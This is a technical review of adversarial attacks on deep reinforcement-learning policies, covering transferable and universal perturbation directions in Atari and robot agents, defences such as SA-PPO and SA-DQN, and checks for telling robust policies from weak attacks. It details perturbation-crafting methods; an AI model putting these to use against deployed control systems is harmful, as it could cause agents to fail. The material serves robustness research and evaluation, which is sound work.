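Korkmaz (2022) calls a vector v a high-sensitivity direction of a policy if adding a small multiple of v to every observation sharply lowers the expected return, while a random direction of the same length leaves the return almost unchanged. The definition uses the return because a changed action isn't always a bad one. The definition sets no threshold for "sharply" or "almost", so the tester has to choose both.

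A linear policy shows how such directions can arise. Suppose the policy has a weight vector w_a for each action a and takes the action with the highest score ⟨w_a, s⟩, the inner product of the weights and the state. Let b be an action that earns nothing in many states where the right action earns a reward. If the attacker adds εw_b to the state, the scores become:

⟨w_b, s + εw_b⟩ = ⟨w_b, s⟩ + ε‖w_b‖²

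⟨w_a, s + εw_b⟩ = ⟨w_a, s⟩ + ε⟨w_a, w_b⟩

Korkmaz assumes that the weight vectors are dissimilar enough that ⟨w_a, w_b⟩ < α‖w_b‖² for some α < 1. Action b then gains more than ε(1 − α)‖w_b‖² relative to every other action. If b is never more than d below the best action, it ranks highest in every state once ε reaches d / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖²).

A random direction in a space with n dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given weight vector, so moving along it typically changes the score by only about 1/√n as much as moving the same distance along the weight vector. For a stack of four Atari frames, √n is 168. Suppose the actions' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and action b's score is never more than 0.5 below the highest score. Then moving any state slightly more than 0.5 along b's weight vector, w_b, makes the agent choose b, while a random move of the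 same length typically changes each score by about 0.003.

The linear-policy argument explains why harmful directions can have a large effect and yet be unlikely to turn up at random. It is less useful for explaining why directions are shared across states, because a linear policy's scores have the same gradients in every state by construction. A deep network's gradients change from state to state, and only experiments can show how similar they are.

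### One direction added to every state

Korkmaz trained Double DQN agents for six Atari games. For each test, Korkmaz computed a perturbation in one randomly chosen state, scaled it to a fixed ℓ2 length and added it to every state of a different episode. That episode came from the same game, another game played by its own agent, or a policy trained by another method. The length was small enough that Gaussian noise of the same length did little harm.

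The results are impact scores:

impact = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − worst score)

The worst score is what the agent gets by taking the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that the agent did as badly as that. The impacts for directions found with the elastic-net attack were:

| Game | New direction in each state | One direction, same game | One direction, another game | Gaussian noise |
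|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

In all six games, a perturbation direction from a single state of the same game did far more harm than noise, and so did a direction from a different game. In JamesBond and CrazyClimber, the direction from the other game did more harm than the game's own.

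Directions found with the Carlini-Wagner attack carried over much less reliably. A direction from the same game had an impact of only 0.118 in BankHeist and 0.019 in JamesBond. Directions from another game did less harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, but had an impact of over 0.9 in RoadRunner and Pong.

Sparsity may explain part of the difference. The elastic-net attack concentrates its changes on fewer pixels, so at the same ℓ2 length it changes those pixels more than Gaussian noise does. A few strongly altered pixels might disturb any network trained on Atari frames, whatever their pattern. A better control would shuffle the positions of the elastic-net changes but keep their sizes. If the shuffled pattern did as much harm, the direction would matter little.

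Each impact is an average over ten episodes, which is enough to distinguish 0.980 from the 0.054 of Gaussian noise in CrazyClimber, but not to establish smaller differences. In TimePilot, 0.517 and 0.312 are only about 1.4 standard errors apart. If all ten episodes used the same direction, the standard errors measure how the return varies between episodes but not between directions. Korkmaz's summary table also doesn't list the other game that each direction came from, and a typical source game may give a lower impact. Repeating the test with 20 directions and a few episodes for each would be more informative than running more episodes with one direction.

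### Why a fixed direction can do more harm than new ones

The most surprising result was in JamesBond, where new perturbations in every state had an impact of 0.098 and a single fixed one had an impact of 0.612. Korkmaz's explanation is that the new perturbations made the agent choose different wrong actions in different states, while the fixed one often pushed it towards the same action, number 12, which kept it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the fixed perturbation left the agent stuck in one place, although almost any other action would probably have freed it.

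Korkmaz measured how strongly the fixed direction favoured one action, as a share of all the actions that it changed:

| Game | Favoured action | Share of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 70.8% |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38.0% |
| JamesBond | 12 | 34.5% |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12, both "left" | 27.9% |
| TimePilot | 1 | 18.5% |

If the changes were spread evenly over RoadRunner's 18 actions, the two "left" actions would receive about 11 per cent of them. They received more than twice that share, but almost three quarters of the changes still went to other actions. In JamesBond, about two thirds of the changes went to actions other than action 12. TimePilot has the lowest share and is also the only game where new perturbations did clearly more harm than a fixed one. This fits the explanation, although five games are too few to establish a pattern.

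A tester can check the explanation without perturbing the agent's inputs. In JamesBond, the tester would replace a fixed share of the agent's actions with action 12 at random times, then do the same with random actions and compare the returns. If action 12 lowers the return much more, a consistent error is enough to explain the result.

### How closely the directions agree

Impact scores measure harm, so they show only indirectly whether the sensitive directions of different states agree. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured agreement from the gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in state i, and let S be a set of n states. The method forms the matrix

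L(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and takes its leading eigenvector, G_S. This is the direction of length 1 along which the gradients have the largest average squared component. To compare S with a second set of states S′, Korkmaz uses the quotient

Λ(S′, S) = (G_S′ᵀ L(S) G_S′) / (G_Sᵀ L(S) G_S)

which runs from 0 to 1. For example, suppose S has two states with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). The leading direction is (1, 0), with an average squared component of 4.5. If the leading direction of S′ is (0.8, 0.6), its average squared component on S is 3.06, and the quotient is 0.68.

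Between independent runs of the same vanilla policy, the quotient was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. The main direction is therefore very stable in Freeway and much less stable in Pong. Yet Pong is the game where a direction from one random state had an impact of 1.0. A fixed perturbation can apparently ruin a policy without matching its most sensitive direction, if it makes the policy choose enough bad actions.

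The quotient compares the main directions of two runs, but it doesn't measure what share of the total squared gradient lies along them. A high quotient therefore doesn't mean that one direction describes every state. In the example, the share is 90 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, two runs could still agree perfectly while most of the sensitivity differed from frame to frame. Studies that use this method should also report the share.

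The main direction also moves when the input changes. In Freeway, rotating the image reduced the quotient from 0.99 to 0.14, and blurring reduced it to 0.27. A direction that an attacker computes from clean emulator frames may therefore fit poorly if the victim sees the game through a slightly tilted camera.

### Universal perturbations

Tekgul and colleagues searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the victim's action in as many states as possible. This is less crude than using a direction from one random state. Their method for DQN is called UAP-S.

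1. The attacker records the states that the victim meets in one episode.
2. The attacker keeps the states where the choice of action matters most, which are those where the softmax of the Q-values has above-average variance.
3. The perturbation r starts at zero.
4. For each state in turn, the attacker checks whether r already changes the action. If it doesn't, DeepFool finds a small addition that does. The attacker adds it to r and clips the result to the budget.
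5. The attacker repeats step 4 until r changes the action in 95 per cent of the states or the search reaches its iteration limit.

UAP-S gives each of the four frames in the stack its own pattern. A variant, UAP-O, averages the gradients over the four frames and uses one pattern for all of them. A simpler method, OSFW(U), averages the loss gradients over the first k recorded states and takes one step of size ε along the sign of the average.

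The clipping step in the published listing is wrong as printed. It takes the sign of a number that is never negative, so an implementation that copied it would set every changed pixel to 1. The step should limit the size of each change to ε and keep its original sign.

The attacks had these effects on DQN agents at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, averaged over ten episodes:

| Attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
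| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, new for each state | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 |

Tekgul and colleagues also tested PPO and A2C agents and added Breakout as a third game. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the attacks removed essentially all of the return in every combination of agent and game except PPO in Freeway. At 0.004, about one grey level, UAP-S removed more than half of the return in every combination. FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for each observation, was the strongest attack overall. Schott and colleagues likewise describe universal perturbations as less effective than perturbations made for each observation.

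Using a stored pattern makes the attack faster during play. In Pong, computing an FGSM perturbation took 48 times as long as adding a stored pattern for the DQN agent, and 78 times as long for the PPO agent. Computing the UAP-S pattern for the DQN agent took 36 seconds beforehand, so it saves total computing time over FGSM only after about 29,000 perturbations. FGSM is fast enough to run easily between two frames, so even an attacker working in real time may benefit more from not needing access to the agent's memory than from the extra speed.

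One recorded episode may be enough partly because Atari episodes look so alike, as Tekgul and colleagues point out. They also tried OSFW(U) on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, and it changed the label of at most 30 per cent of the images. The published figure for the original universal attack on which UAP-S is based is 78 per cent. Averaging gradients seems to work well when the inputs have a lot in common, as the frames of one game do.

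A few fixed masks can control DQN agents even when episodes are not nearly identical. Hussenot and colleagues tested their CopyCAT masks with an emulator that sometimes repeats the previous action at random, which makes episodes diverge. They attacked five DQN agents per game and ran 80 episodes for each. With one stored mask per action, the attacker could turn more than 99 per cent of the agent's actions into the ones it wanted. When the attacker chose masks to copy the actions of an agent trained with Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, the attacked agents reached Rainbow's higher scores. A mask for Space Invaders with a pixel limit of 0.03 had an ℓ2 length of 0.78, less than a third of the length of an FGSM perturbation with the same limit.

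When a policy's input is a vector of joint angles and velocities, a universal perturbation adds a constant error to each sensor reading. Tekgul and colleagues found that such attacks on PPO agents for Walker2d and Humanoid needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective, four times the usual Walker2d budget. In Walker2d, the universal perturbation did more harm than FGSM at budgets of 0.12 and above. Both attacks used a loss that lowers the state value V. Lowering V often fails to cause a harmful action, so the high budget may be due more to a poor choice of loss than to a robust policy.

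### The non-robust-feature explanation

The leading explanation for shared directions comes from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They define a feature f as a function from the input to a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if

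E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Suppose a faint texture averages 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, so its usefulness is 0.5. If a small perturbation can move the feature by 2 in either direction, its worst-case usefulness is −1.5. The texture is a non-robust feature because it helps the classifier on clean images but misleads it under attack.

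Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a classifier on images that look mislabelled. For each image in CIFAR-10, they chose a random target class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier predict that class. They then labelled the image with the target class and trained a new classifier on the resulting dataset. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", with only the perturbation connecting it to cats. The new classifier was right on 63.3 per cent of ordinary test images, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 43.7 per cent when each class always received the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of real images.

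Networks trained on similar data may learn similar non-robust features, which could explain why perturbations carry over between them. Korkmaz (2022) applies this idea to Atari. If a direction pushes many different states towards one action, the policy may be using a pattern along that direction as a sign that the action is right. Korkmaz concludes that agents for different games learn correlated non-robust features from their training environments.

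The Atari evidence is weaker than the evidence from classifiers because it lacks the relabelling test. To run this test on a policy, one could perturb frames so that a trained agent chooses a random target action, then train a new network to predict the targets from the perturbed frames. If the new network played the clean game better than chance, the perturbations would contain features useful for playing.

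Even in classifiers, not every perturbation uses such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. They train four more networks from different random starting weights and measure how much the perturbation changes the networks' average output, relative to how much that output differs between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 suggests that the perturbation uses a real feature of the data, and a value near 0 suggests a bug. A large share of the successful perturbations were bugs when the budget was small, but most used features when it was larger.

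If policies behave the same way, attacks with very small budgets may depend heavily on the victim's exact weights. The method is harder to apply to policies because it assumes that separately trained networks learn nearly the same decision boundaries, and Hussenot and colleagues point out that networks vary more between training runs in reinforcement learning.

### Architecture, preprocessing and game screens

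Shared directions may not require learned features. Hussenot and colleagues also attacked untrained DQN agents with random weights, and both fixed masks and FGSM could make these agents follow a trained Rainbow policy. The masks were computed for the untrained networks, so the result does not explain transfer between trained agents. It does show that a perturbation can work across many states without exploiting a useful pattern, so the existence of such directions is weak evidence for non-robust features.

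Transfer between games is also hard to explain by useful features alone. A pattern that helps an agent follow the ball in Pong has no obvious use in CrazyClimber, and the same action number can mean different things in the two games. But the agents share other things, such as frame preprocessing and general network design, and many Atari screens have large areas of uniform colour and a score display near an edge. Any of these could make the same pixels influential in several games.

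Korkmaz (2022) varied the architecture by adding a perturbation computed on one version of Double DQN to the observations of agents trained with four versions. The impact was 1.0 for all four when the direction came from the same game, and at least 0.966 when it came from another game. However, the four versions are similar, and the test used only Pong, where almost any effective attack reaches the maximum impact. A more informative experiment would compute a direction on an untrained network and add it to the observations of a trained agent. If that direction did as much harm as one from a trained network, learned features could not be the cause.

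A later study of robot arms gives some evidence on architecture. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five algorithms that learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards and process camera images with the same type of network, ResNet-18. They computed universal perturbations with a budget of 16 grey levels and tested them on three tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). The table gives the success rates of Diffusion Policy, one of the five algorithms, under perturbations from different sources.

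| Source of the perturbation | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| The victim itself | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Same algorithm, separate training run | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Simple behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Perturbations did not always transfer between policies that shared an image network and a task. The perturbation from simple behaviour cloning did serious harm in Can, but almost none in Lift or Square. In Lift, even a perturbation from another training run of the same algorithm had hardly any effect, so much of the harm there seems to depend on one set of weights. Lift also tolerates mistakes better than the other tasks, which may hide some of the transfer.

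Kalra and colleagues report that transferred perturbations cut success in Lift by up to 88 per cent. The largest drop, from 0.95 to 0.11, was for a policy with recurrent memory, but random noise alone reduced that policy's success to 0.41. The researchers leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, architecture, loss functions or similar behaviour.

### Transfer to robustly trained policies

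Korkmaz (2022) also added directions from vanilla agents to the observations of agents trained to resist perturbations, using the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed for Double DQN. The impacts were:

| Game of the robust agent | Vanilla direction, same game | Vanilla direction, another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.023 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 0.659 | 0.019 |
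| BankHeist | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.061 |

In Pong and BankHeist, the robust agents lost about as much as the vanilla agents had lost to directions from their own game. The impact was much lower only in RoadRunner, at 0.397 for the robust agents compared with 0.961 for the vanilla agents.

These losses do not mean that the training failed against the kind of perturbation it was designed for, because the robust agents had trained against changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, whereas Korkmaz limited the ℓ2 length, which allows larger changes to fewer pixels. Changing every pixel of a single 84 by 84 frame by 1/255, or one grey level, gives an ℓ2 length of 0.33. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over 100 pixels changes each by about eight grey levels.

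The results of Tekgul and colleagues support this reading. Robust Pong agents from Zhang and colleagues kept a perfect score of 21 under FGSM and all the universal perturbations at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which is more than twice the training budget. At 0.02, their returns under the universal perturbations fell to about −21. If Korkmaz's robust agents were similar, the directions from vanilla agents that defeated them in Pong probably changed some pixels by more than 0.01.

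Korkmaz concluded in 2022 that robust and vanilla policies share the same high-sensitivity directions. Two of Korkmaz's other studies suggest a more complicated relationship. Korkmaz (2021) computed minimal Carlini-Wagner perturbations, all smaller than 1/255 per pixel, for robust and vanilla agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. A Fourier transform then split each perturbation into high spatial frequencies, which are fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, and low ones, which are broad patches of lighter or darker pixels. The robust agents' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies.

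The 2021 study also set one pixel at a time to zero and, when this changed the agent's action, recorded how much the Q-value fell. It measured how widely these falls were spread across pixels by dividing their ℓ1 norm by their ℓ2 norm. The square of this ratio would equal the number of influential pixels if they all mattered equally. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for the vanilla agent and 1.95 for the robust one, equivalent to about 2,480 and 4 equally influential pixels. In RoadRunner, the equivalent numbers are about 1,100 and 130. The robust agents were therefore sensitive to fewer single pixels, but a sparse perturbation could still exploit those that remained.

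Korkmaz (2024) likewise found that the main sensitive directions of robust policies were concentrated in different parts of the screen from those of vanilla policies. This conflicts with the claim that the directions are the same, but not with the transfer results, because a vanilla direction can defeat a robust policy without being its most sensitive one if the perturbation is large enough. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the robust policy's gradient varied more from state to state than the vanilla policy's. Korkmaz standardised the gradients before comparing them, so the robust policy's gradients may still have been smaller in absolute terms.

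Testers can use transferred directions as an extra check on a robust policy. This takes little compute, particularly because it does not require the policy's gradients. It cannot replace an attack computed on the policy itself, since the policy may be most vulnerable in directions where a vanilla agent is not.

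## Telling a robust policy from a weak attack

A policy may keep its return under attack because it is robust, or because the attack missed the perturbations that would have made it fail. The return is equally high in both cases, so a tester has to try other attacks before calling the policy robust.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image-classification defences from one conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on denying the attacker useful gradients. Using better attacks with the same perturbation budgets, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Their list of warning signs also applies to policies, although a policy's return measures an attack's success less directly than a classifier's accuracy does.

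### Adversarial training

The checks matter most for policies trained to withstand perturbations. One way to train them is adversarial training, in which an attacker perturbs the agent's observations and the agent learns from the actions it then takes.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents this way, applying the attack that lowers V at either half or all of the time steps. In Hopper, the two agents earned 174 and 6 without any attack, compared with 3,168 for the vanilla agent. The strongest attack lowered the second agent's return by only 2.5 points because that return was already close to zero. A return under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the clean return.

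The collapse probably came from details of the setup. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained another Hopper agent against a critic-based attack, and it earned a return of 2,755 without an attack. But it was less robust than vanilla PPO, with a return of 291 under the strongest attack, compared with 636.

In the 2020 results for DDPG, agents trained with half of their steps under attack have the same clean returns as the vanilla agents in all five tasks, including the standard deviations. One row is probably a copy of the other, so the clean performance of those agents is unknown.

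Adversarial training has worked better in some Atari games. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained PPO agents on episodes played entirely under attack. The attack used seven PGD steps and a budget of 4, apparently in grey levels. The agents seem to have learned to resist the perturbations in Boxing, but in Space Invaders the strongest attack still lowered returns significantly.

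### The smoothness regulariser

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SA-PPO, lets the agent train on clean observations but adds a penalty to the PPO loss:

κ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ))

The penalty is large if some allowed perturbation would change the action distribution a lot. The constant κ sets the penalty's weight. If κ is too large, the policy also responds too little to real differences between states. With κ = 1, a Hopper agent in the 2021 study scored only 1,436 without an attack, compared with 3,705 for the SA-PPO agent in the main results.

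Finding the maximum is the same problem that the MAD attack solves. One version of SA-PPO uses ten steps of noisy gradient search (SGLD), which may miss the worst perturbation. The other uses convex relaxation, which overestimates the maximum, so lowering the estimate also limits the true value. SA-DQN applies the same idea to DQN but uses a margin instead of the KL divergence and PGD instead of SGLD.

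The SGLD results call for some caution because *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that the original code implemented the SGLD search incorrectly and that later code bases inherited the error.

### Check 1: random noise of equal size

If random noise does as much harm as the attack, using the gradient has not made the attack more effective. For this test, the noise has to be the same size as the attack. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε, whereas FGSM moves nearly every input by the full ε. Adding ε or −ε to each input at random gives a fairer comparison.

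Qiaoben and colleagues used the same budget for two BeamRider agents. Noise lowered the A2C agent's return only from 15,222 to 14,939, while gradient attacks lowered it to between 188 and 586, so the budget was suitable for finding sensitive directions in that agent. It was too large for the DQN agent, which lost 57 per cent of its return to noise alone.

Random search can also expose a broken gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If some of them change the output where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is not working properly. A tester can do this on a few dozen recorded frames, without playing whole episodes.

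### Check 2: more steps and restarts

An attack with more steps should reach at least as high a loss as one with fewer. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks to convergence, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps, while tests on policies often stop at ten.

Qiaoben and colleagues tested an A2C agent that scored 13,564 in Q*bert without an attack. With each of four losses, single-step FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD, cutting the agent's score to between 47 and 193, compared with between 301 and 437 for PGD. Both attacks were strong enough to show that this agent is not robust, but the same weakness in PGD could make a sturdier agent look robust.

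An agent may earn a lower return under FGSM than under PGD because PGD's search failed or because the loss favors the wrong actions. The second may have happened with *RoAd-RL*'s DQN agent. Running both attacks on the same recorded frames and comparing the losses they reach distinguishes between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the convex version of SA-DQN against 10-step and 50-step attacks with a budget of 1/255. The last column of the table gives the share of actions that they proved would stay the same under any perturbation within the budget.

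| Game | SA-DQN version | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | – | 0% |
| Pong | Convex | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | – | 0% |
| Freeway | Convex | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | – | 0% |
| BankHeist | Convex | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | – | 0% |
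| RoadRunner | Convex | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

The 50-step results are less reassuring than they look. If Zhang and colleagues used their typical step size of ε/K, 50 steps follow much the same path as 10, in smaller increments. Several random starts with a larger step size would search more of the allowed region. This wider search matters most in RoadRunner, where over half of the actions have no certificate.

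### Check 3: several losses

SA-PPO shows why one loss is not enough. These are the returns of the 2020 agents, where the V column is the attack that lowers the state value:

| Environment | SA-PPO version | No attack | Random noise | V | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SGLD | 3,523 | 3,080 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
| Hopper | Convex | 3,704 | 3,709 | 3,698 | 3,443 | 1,236 |
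| Walker2d | SGLD | 4,912 | 4,895 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,606 |
| Walker2d | Convex | 4,487 | 4,475 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 |
| Humanoid | SGLD | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,587 | 6,586 | 6,201 |
| Humanoid | Convex | 6,401 | 6,208 | 6,398 | 6,380 | 4,707 |

In Hopper, the SA-PPO agent trained with SGLD lost 15 per cent of its return under MAD and 60 per cent under Robust Sarsa. MAD maximises the same quantity that SA-PPO's penalty keeps small, so a good result under MAD mainly shows that training reduced that quantity. A robustness test needs at least one attack that uses a different loss from the one used in training.

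The regulariser did help, since every SA-PPO agent kept a higher return under Robust Sarsa than the vanilla agent for the same task.

A badly fitted critic can hide a policy's weakness. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the Sarsa critic without its smoothness penalty, the SGLD agent in Hopper scored 3,643 under attack, slightly more than it scored without an attack.

For discrete actions, Wang proposes a loss that uses value information without a Q-network. The attacker maximises

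−Σₐ π(a | x̂) log π(a | x)

where x is the true observation and x̂ the perturbed one. If the action probabilities are a softmax of the Q-values, log π(a | x) is a rescaled Q-value plus a constant. Raising the loss then lowers the expected Q-value of the chosen action. Wang derives this relation for optimal policies, so for a real agent it is only approximate.

All three gradient attacks in Wang's study ruined the performance of vanilla PPO agents. The attacks differed clearly only against adversarially trained Space Invaders agents, whose returns fell significantly more under the new loss than under the older ones. A tester therefore can't assume that the loss that works best against a vanilla agent will also work best against a robust one.

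### Check 4: larger budgets

An attacker with an unlimited budget can show the policy any observation, so the return should collapse. If it does not, either the attack is failing or the policy ignores its observations, as one of *RoAd-RL*'s highway agents may have done.

A simple baseline is to show the policy the same recorded frame at every step. An attack whose budget covers the full pixel range should do at least as much harm as the most harmful of several such frames.

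The return should also fall, or at least not rise, as the budget grows. Tekgul and colleagues' robust Pong agents passed this check, keeping a perfect score at a budget of 0.01 and collapsing at 0.02. The collapse shows that the attacks can work against these agents, which makes the perfect score at 0.01 more credible.

### Check 5: masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients, and each can also occur in a policy:

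- **Operations without a useful derivative.** Rounding a frame to 8 bits has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can round normally in the forward pass and treat rounding as if it did nothing in the backward pass.
- **Randomness.** If the policy samples something internally, a gradient from one sample may point the wrong way. Averaging over many samples corrects this.
- **Long chains of computation.** Gradients can vanish or explode on the way back through a policy that refines its input in many repeated steps. The attacker can instead search over a different variable, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through all the steps.

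Another warning sign is that an attacker with less information does more damage. In 2021, the SA-PPO agent for Ant kept a return of 4,662 under MAD, but an attacker who could only imitate the agent and attack the imitation lowered the agent's return to 4,079. The gap is more than four standard errors, so MAD missed perturbations that do more harm. The gradient may have been masked, or MAD may have pushed the action in a harmless direction.

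### Check 6: action certificates

A certificate can settle what an attack cannot, because it covers every perturbation within the budget. For each alternative action a, convex relaxation computes a number uₐ(s) such that

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ≤ uₐ(s) for every ŝ in B(s)

where a* is the action chosen in the true state. If uₐ(s) is negative for every alternative, no allowed perturbation can change the action.

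A small network shows how the bound works and why it may fail. Suppose the inputs are x₁ and x₂, the hidden units are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the only alternative action's Q-value minus the chosen one's is

max(z₁, 0) − 2 max(z₂, 0) − 0.9

At the input (0.5, 0.3), the difference is −0.5. With ε = 0.1, z₁ can rise to 1.0 and z₂ can fall to 0, so a bound that treats the two units separately is 0.1 and cannot certify the action. But z₁ is highest when x₁ is 0.6 and z₂ is lowest when x₁ is 0.4, so both cannot happen at once. The true maximum is −0.1, so the action is safe. With ε = 0.05, the same bound is −0.2, which certifies the action.

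An action without a certificate is therefore not necessarily vulnerable. The PGD version of SA-DQN kept a perfect score in Pong under attack, even though none of its actions were certified. It may be as robust in Pong as the convex version, but only the convex version comes with a proof.

Proofs about the return quickly become impractical once some actions lack certificates. If n states each allow m possible actions, there are up to mⁿ episodes to check (Zhang and colleagues print nᵐ, which is wrong). At BankHeist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would have about 16 uncertified ones. With two possible actions for each, there would be 65,536 episodes to check, even if none of these actions led to further uncertified states. At RoadRunner's rate, 525 of the 1,000 decisions would be uncertified.

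### Have attacks broken the certificates?

In the 2021 results, Carlini-Wagner perturbations below 1/255 changed the actions of SA-DQN agents in three games. Korkmaz, who describes the agents as certified at 1/255, concluded that the attack overcomes the certified defence. But a certificate applies to one state and one set of weights, so the results conflict with the certification only if the attack succeeded in a certified state.

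In RoadRunner, 52.5 per cent of the actions had no certificate, so attacks could have succeeded on many of them. The share in BankHeist was only 1.6 per cent, but that is still many frames over several episodes. Freeway is harder to explain, because Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their fifty episodes. Korkmaz's agent may have come from another training run, visited other states, or been the PGD version, which had no certified actions in any game.

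Computing uₐ(s) for the exact frame and weights in a successful attack would settle the question. If every value is negative, one of the two programs must contain an error, perhaps in the pixel scale. Until someone does this computation, the report is good evidence that SA-DQN agents have vulnerable states, but not that a certificate has failed. Changing the agent's action also might not reduce its reward.

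### Adversaries that plan ahead

Even a per-step attack that passes all these checks gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because it ignores its own later perturbations. Written with Q-values, the equation for the optimal adversary becomes

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q̃(s, a)

Q̃(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

A critic-based attack solves the first line with the ordinary Q in place of Q̃, as if the attack would stop after the current step. Suppose the attacker can cause action A or action B, with ordinary Q-values of 10 and 9. The per-step attack causes B because its value is lower. But if A puts a walker in a state where the next perturbation will make it fall, Q̃ may be 2 for A and still 9 for B. The optimal adversary then causes A, even if the victim would have chosen A anyway.

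Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to the true values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. This is practical only when there are few states.

For larger problems, the 2021 study trains the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary receives the true state, outputs a perturbation and earns the negative of the victim's reward. It needs no gradients from the victim.

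The learned adversary made the vanilla Ant agent walk backwards, which lowered its return to −872, compared with 268 under Robust Sarsa. It also lowered the SA-PPO Walker2d agent's return to 2,908, compared with 3,668 under the strongest per-step attack.

Learned adversaries can also fail. Nakanishi and colleagues used SAC to train the two adversaries that brought the returns of their smoother PPO agent for Walker2d below 300. When they trained the same two designs with PPO instead, the agent kept returns of 4,101 and 3,967. The standard deviations of about 900 under the SAC-trained adversaries would fit twenty episodes in which the agent fell early in nineteen and performed almost normally in one.

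Qiaoben and colleagues' attack, which uses a deceptive policy, beat the learned adversary on three of four vanilla MuJoCo agents. In Hopper, it reduced the agent's return to 112, while the learned adversary reduced it to 637. An adversary described as "optimal" may therefore still leave the agent's return well above its worst case.

A policy may also look robust because the adversary's training settings were tuned on a different agent. Andam and colleagues trained agents with six defences and attacked them with 432 configurations of one learned adversary. The most damaging 5 per cent of configurations overlapped little from one defence to another. When they sampled up to 56 settings at random for Robust Sarsa, they found no attack stronger than the best from a full grid of 432.

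### Check 7: many training runs

Two agents trained with the same code can differ greatly in robustness, so a tester should attack several and report the median. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents for each PPO and SA-PPO setup. Under the strongest attack, the median SA-PPO agent did better than the median PPO agent, so SA-PPO's advantage probably didn't come from one lucky run.

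The relevant figure for each agent is its lowest return under any attack, not its average, because a real attacker would choose the most effective attack. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under the 432 configurations. The agent with the best mean and median return failed catastrophically under some of them, while another agent never did.

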